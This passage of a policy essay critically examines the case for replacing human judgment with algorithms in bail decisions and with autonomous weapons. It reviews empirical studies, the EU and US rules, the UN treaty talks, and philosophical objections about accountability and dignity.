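To check for this, the researchers compared judges who handled similar cases but differed greatly in leniency. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, because their later behavior was on record. The model then chose which of these people to jail, until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. Its choices would have prevented more missed appearances than the stricter judge's did. This supports the claim that the model ranked defendants better than the judges did. The largest estimated gains still depend on assumptions about people whom even lenient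 judges jailed.

### What judges do with the scores

Courts would get these gains only if they followed the model. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases from before and after. The share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Woods uses this study to argue that people can lose the benefits of a good tool by ignoring it. But missed appearances and pretrial crime also rose, so ignoring the tool had some benefit.

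In a later study of sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges overrode some risk scores because the defendants were young. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more, but judges have long been lenient toward them because they consider the young less blameworthy. This leniency is a mistake if the only goal of sentencing is to prevent crime, but it may not be if punishment should also reflect blame.

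The most rigorous test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officials deciding bail received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, in a randomly chosen half of cases. A formula turned the score into a recommendation for cash bail or release without payment.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the scores changed decisions but didn't measurably change what happened afterward. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, officials released 45 percent without payment when they saw the score and 58 percent when they didn't. Across all defendants, 28 percent had new criminal activity before their cases ended when officials saw the scores, compared with 27 percent when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed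 appearances, days in jail and racial disparities didn't measurably change either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons: the score poorly separated risky defendants from safe ones, and only about 5 percent of defendants would have behaved differently under a different bail decision. If the second is right, even a perfect score could have achieved little.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used 1,891 first-arrest cases from the same trial to compare decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the score, and by the score alone. They counted two kinds of mistakes: demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and releasing someone without payment who was then arrested again. Seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Relying on the score alone would have led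 to needless bail more often, and so would relying on Llama 3, an open language model the researchers also tested.

Which arrangement is better again depends on values. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the judge clearly did better than the score if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio the data were inconclusive, and the score didn't clearly do better at any ratio they tried. This doesn't match Woods's ranking, in which a human and a machine together do worst.

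The trial also differs from the New York study in ways that may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kleinberg's team compared its model with judges who jailed the same number of people, while the Dane County formula recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. A more lenient formula might have done better. Kleinberg's model was also trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and the Dane County comparison used interim data that the researchers present as an illustration. The trial is a good reason not to let that score replace judges in Dane County, but it is weak evidence of what a better score could do.

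The county showed the opposite of robophobia by not waiting for the results. In January 2020, it began supplying the scores for all eligible defendants in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Removing the human

Woods suggests that if people waste an algorithm's advantage, one answer is to ban them from some decisions. The best support for this is a study of bail judges in an American city by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang. When the judges overrode an algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

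People can also catch a machine's errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. A fully automated system would have acted on the faulty scores until somebody noticed.

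So there isn't a strong case for either removing judges entirely or letting every judge override scores freely. A court could track whose overrides turn out well and give those judges more freedom. It could also remove the judge from the decision only when a score favors release, as SB 10 would have done for many low-risk defendants. Someone wrongly scored as high-risk would then still get a hearing, but a dangerous person wrongly scored as low-risk could be released.

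### A right to a human decision

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that defendants deserve a human judge even if a machine is more accurate, because in a democracy the people who judge others should themselves be subject to judgment. A human judge could one day be a defendant, unlike a machine. Woods treats this argument as a rationalization of a gut feeling, but valuing equality between judge and judged isn't an error of prediction. The stronger objection is that defendants suffer from a less accurate judge's mistakes, and someone wrongly jailed may get little comfort from knowing that the judge could, in theory, be jailed too.

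Woods also presents the legal scholar Aziz Huq as a skeptic of machine justice, conceding only in a footnote that Huq finds most arguments for a right to a human decision unconvincing. As Cox (2026) notes in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

Cox criticizes both the defenders of human judges and the defenders of machines. The first group says that people can explain their decisions and complex machines can't. But a conscientious judge may be unsure what justice requires and sensibly hedge between several views, and the written opinion may not reveal this. The second group replies that people are entitled only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. According to Cox, this assumes that the designers know what "better" means, since they usually have to fix the machine's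 goal in advance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that jailing someone needlessly is just as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, and a 40 percent chance that it is ten times as bad. If the designer picks the likelier view, the machine will jail anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of reoffending. If the designer instead averages the two views, weighted by their probabilities, needless jailing counts as 4.6 times as bad, and the threshold rises to 82 percent.

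A designer could build in the average, so this objection doesn't apply to every possible machine, but it shows how much can depend on a choice that a defendant never sees. Woods comes close to this point when he writes that if people don't want to state their goal, perhaps because they don't know it, "an algorithm is the wrong choice".

### Current rules

European law does favor humans regardless of accuracy. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The Act's preamble adds that humans must still make the final decision in court. The Act justifies the ban by the presumption of innocence, which requires authorities to judge people by what they have done. That is a serious reason, but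 judges who deny bail also make predictions about people who haven't been convicted.

American states mostly regulate the tools instead of banning them. California passed SB 36 in 2019 to make agencies evaluate their pretrial tools, though VentureBeat reported that experts doubted the state knew how to assess fairness. Idaho requires developers to open their tools to public inspection. Illinois doesn't let judges deny release solely because of a score, and it gives defense lawyers the scoring system so they can challenge it.

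Nobody asks judges to publish their error rates or submit to validation every few years, as the rules for risk scores require. By Woods's standards that is unequal treatment, but he accepts that one bad algorithm can do more damage than one bad judge because it affects so many cases. Testing a tool is also much easier than testing a judge, so these rules seem reasonable. Publishing more about judges' records would make sense too.

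### How far courts should defer to machines

Woods discusses the role of courts in a forthcoming article, *A Deference Regime for Machines*. One of its examples, according to Krieger, is Arkansas, where a state agency replaced caseworkers' judgment with an algorithm and many people lost some of their care. They sued, and the courts had to decide how closely to examine the algorithm's decisions. Woods sees this as an old problem, because courts have long had to decide how far to trust other decision-makers, such as government agencies and company directors.

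The comparison is useful because courts usually defer for a reason, such as expertise or a careful process, and they can stop deferring. By the same logic, a score that predicts well for local defendants and is open to inspection would deserve more deference than a secret one that nobody has tested locally. The comparison with human judges would be awkward, since appeals courts already defer heavily to their sentencing decisions without asking how accurate the judges' predictions are.

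The new article seems to refine Woods's position without reversing it. Krieger reports that Woods still wants legal services to adopt AI faster. In *Robophobia*, he considered excluding people from some decisions altogether, whereas under a system of deference a human court could still overrule the machine.

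## Autonomous weapons: the demand that a human decide to use force

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention once somebody has switched it on. Some have existed for decades, such as the guns on warships that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves because a sailor would react too slowly. Most of the controversy is about weapons that would choose which people to kill.

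Woods argues that autonomous weapons promise to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, yet campaigners want to ban them and American policy requires human judgment. He concludes that policy favors human decision-makers at the expense of civilians.

### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

Woods takes the first premise from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or enraged by a friend's death, and Arkin argued in 2010 that a machine would have none of these problems. He also argued that it wouldn't need to shoot first to protect itself and could report crimes that soldiers cover up. He cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent civilian.

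He also pointed to the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. This is a good example for Woods because the ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending toward them.

Arkin's remedy was an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He had tried it only in simulation. He didn't expect perfection, but predicted that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers in narrow tasks. Woods doesn't mention that Arkin later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet that standard.

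Woods's other source is a paper that the US government submitted to United Nations talks in 2018. It described ways that automation could spare civilians, such as munitions that disarm themselves and weapons that hit their targets more precisely. These benefits are plausible, but many don't require a machine to choose the target. The United States also wanted to keep developing autonomous weapons, so its claims call for the same caution that Woods urges elsewhere about trusting companies that profit from their machines.

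In *Robophobia*, Woods wrote only that autonomous weapons "promise" to reduce civilian casualties. Krieger's later profile makes a stronger claim, listing them among technologies that have been "objectively proven safer and more reliable than humans". The words are Krieger's, not Woods's, and the profile gives no evidence for the claim.

Proof would require something like Waymo's crash figures, with researchers comparing civilian deaths caused by machines and by soldiers on similar missions, in similar places and under similar orders. Neither Woods nor Krieger cites such a comparison. A raw count would mislead, because a ship's missile defenses usually fire over open water, where there are few civilians to hit. Tesla's Autopilot figures have the same problem.

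A weapon with the same measured accuracy could be acceptable in one place and appalling in another, depending on the proportion of civilians there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon correctly classifies 99 percent of fighters and 99 percent of civilians. At a base with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it would mark 891 fighters and one civilian as targets. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it would mark 99 fighters and 99 civilians.

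### Evidence from recent wars

Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes a growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. But activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have been used only in select instances. Drone strikes in general are therefore weak evidence of what autonomous weapons do to civilians.

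In the best-known early case, UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a link to an operator, against retreating fighters. The investigators didn't establish whether the drones had picked their own targets or how many people they had hit.

There is much more evidence about drones that people fly. UN monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, although their cameras should have helped operators recognize civilians. A UN commission later concluded that Russian operators in the Kherson region had hunted civilians deliberately. So a human decision to fire can do little to protect civilians.

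Replacing those operators with machines might not have helped, though. Arkin's forecast assumes an army that wants to obey the law but fails under stress, whereas an army that wants to kill civilians could program its machines to do so.

The war in Gaza provides evidence about how humans approve a machine's suggestions. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. They also said commanders had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target independently.

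People authorized the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. If the officers' account is right, it supports Woods's doubts about keeping a human in the loop, because a 20-second check adds little. But commanders set the policy on how many civilian deaths to accept, and a more accurate machine following it would still have killed many civilians.

Woods also worries about the opposite problem, in which a person overrides a machine that was right. If an army builds a robot that won't shoot in anger, he writes, letting soldiers override it could bring anger back into the decision to shoot. Soldiers could misuse an override that lets them order the robot to fire. But if they can only stop an attack, they can't use that power to shoot anyone, though a mistaken veto might leave an attacker free to kill.

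### What the Pentagon requires

Woods's main example of American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept that requirement.

Woods's conclusion that a robot's performance "is capped at human performance" doesn't follow, because the rule doesn't require a person to approve each target. American officials explained in another 2018 paper, which Woods quotes, that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon, and the weapon may then identify targets better than any human could.

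The directive does require three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, on top of the usual reviews. They look for evidence that the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions and that the designers have reduced the risk of failures. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships from incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency.

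The military does treat autonomous weapons and soldiers unequally, since no soldier needs the approval of three senior officials before going to war. But it tests soldiers in training, and it would be odd to field a new weapon without testing it. The officials' review would harm civilians only if it delayed or blocked a weapon that would have spared them, and Woods gives no example of such a weapon.

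Woods also complains that autonomous weapons must be more certain of their targets than soldiers must be before they may fire. This standard follows from Arkin's own argument. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, but a robot can wait because losing it costs the army only money. Holding the robot to the soldier's standard would waste much of this advantage.

### Campaigners and the treaty talks

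Human Rights Watch helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. By the time Woods wrote, 30 countries and 165 organizations had called for a complete ban. He wrote that the movement "increasingly looks like it will succeed", citing a 2017 article that predicted talks in Geneva would produce a ban.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step toward treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries then proposed that the convention's members start negotiating binding rules at a conference in November.

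Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). ABC News reported that activists blamed the United States as well as Russia for the weak result.

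In the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, 163 states have backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Assembly resolutions can't bind countries to a ban. These states could write a treaty outside the Geneva process, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the states that make autonomous weapons could refuse to join.

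Many proposals also call for less than a complete ban. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restricting the rest. Deen reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked the November conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Under rules like the Red Cross's, ships could keep their missile defenses.

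Woods is right that many campaigners would object to a machine choosing to kill people no matter how accurate it became. But their preference hasn't become international law, and the countries developing the weapons have mostly got what they wanted.

### What the public thinks

Woods adds that the campaign reflects public opinion, citing a survey published by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in 2013 that found 55 percent of Americans opposed to autonomous weapons and 26 percent in favor. The survey didn't test what people would think if the weapons were safer than soldiers.

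In a 2016 experiment, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American troops. In an experiment published in 2024, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons operated by people. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern about human dignity increased opposition.

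People give more principled reasons when pollsters ask them directly. In a 28-country Ipsos survey for the campaign, published in 2021, about two-thirds of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines shouldn't be allowed to kill. Some of them would presumably keep that view whatever the evidence. But the experiments suggest that many opponents expect machines to make more mistakes, and those opponents would be responsive to evidence rather than robophobic.

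### If machines did kill fewer civilians

The philosopher MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, defends autonomous weapons on principle. He argues that the rule of law means applying the same rules impartially to everyone, and that people are too biased, tired and weak-willed to do this well. He adds that programmers can work out a machine's rules at leisure, with others checking for mistakes and bias, and that the machine will then follow those rules in combat. Like Woods, he holds that the machine need only do as well as a fallible human.

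MacIntosh imagines a country that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears its allies will use the weapons for revenge. It could send autonomous weapons it had programmed itself, which might win the war without massacring the losers.

Two of MacIntosh's own remarks complicate this. He says that perception is more difficult to automate than applying rules, and telling a fighter from a farmer depends on perception. Machine vision is far better now than in 2016, but fighters disguise themselves. He also says that understanding law includes knowing when to break it. Soldiers sometimes refuse to carry out a massacre, but a government planning one could build machines without the ability to refuse.

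Some objections to autonomous weapons would stand even if a careful study showed that the weapons killed half as many civilians as human soldiers did on the same missions.

One concern is that machines can repeat an error on a huge scale. Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a farmer's tool for a rifle. If their mistakes are independent, about ten soldiers will get it wrong, and almost never more than 25. If 1,000 machines run identical software, there might be a 1 percent chance that all of them get it wrong. The average is still ten mistakes, but a short study would probably miss the rare case in which all 1,000 machines make one. Engineers can correct a shared fault in every machine at once, but only after they have found it.

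Woods gives too little weight to such rare disasters. He recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 distrusted a computer's false warning of an American missile attack. Woods thinks the story's popularity shows how much people fear handing control to machines. But one mistaken nuclear war could kill more people than machines would save through decades of better average performance.

Autonomous weapons might also make it easier for leaders to start wars, because they would risk fewer of their own soldiers. If the weapons halved civilian deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, civilian deaths would rise by half. A study of individual missions couldn't detect this increase. The objection could still be right even though it also applies to missiles and piloted drones, which reduce the risk to soldiers too.

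The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He reasoned that the programmers might not have foreseen the crime, the commander couldn't control the weapon, and punishing a machine makes no sense. MacIntosh replies that sending a robot into battle isn't very different from sending a soldier, whom a commander doesn't directly control either. He cites the legal scholar Jens Ohlin, who argues that the law can hold responsible the people who set such a system in motion.

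That works if a commander uses a weapon recklessly, but less well if a thoroughly tested weapon unexpectedly attacks a school, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. Human mistakes often go unpunished for the same reason. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the United States paid compensation to the victims' families but disciplined nobody. Governments could at least promise to compensate anyone their autonomous weapons unlawfully harm, much as British insurers must pay the victims of self-driving cars. Fewer deaths would make the problem smaller, but the families of those killed might still have nobody to hold to account.

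The objection from dignity would apply even if autonomous weapons were perfectly accurate. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued that a human should deliberate before taking a life, and that a machine reduces its victim to a target. The usual reply is that an artillery crew doesn't deliberate about each person its shells will kill, and nobody deliberates when a landmine goes off. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts those weapons, but most countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

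In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, the legal scholar Brownsword claims more cautiously that lethal autonomous weapons might indirectly weaken respect for human dignity and the right to life. He thinks people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, so a society should preserve the conditions for moral choice. He recommends that international agencies monitor the effects of smart machines, but he doesn't want to halt their development.

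Woods deals with claims like Heyns's in one sentence, saying that his approach implicitly rejects any "right" to have humans do certain tasks. His footnote cites only Huq's article on human decisions, which isn't about weapons. He could have made a stronger case by arguing that a civilian who faced a 2 percent risk of death from soldiers and a 1 percent risk from machines would have good reason to prefer the machines, and might find it strange to accept the higher risk for the sake of dignity. But that argument is weaker for enemy fighters, whom the weapons are meant to kill. They would gain from the switch to machines only if the machines were also better at recognizing surrender.
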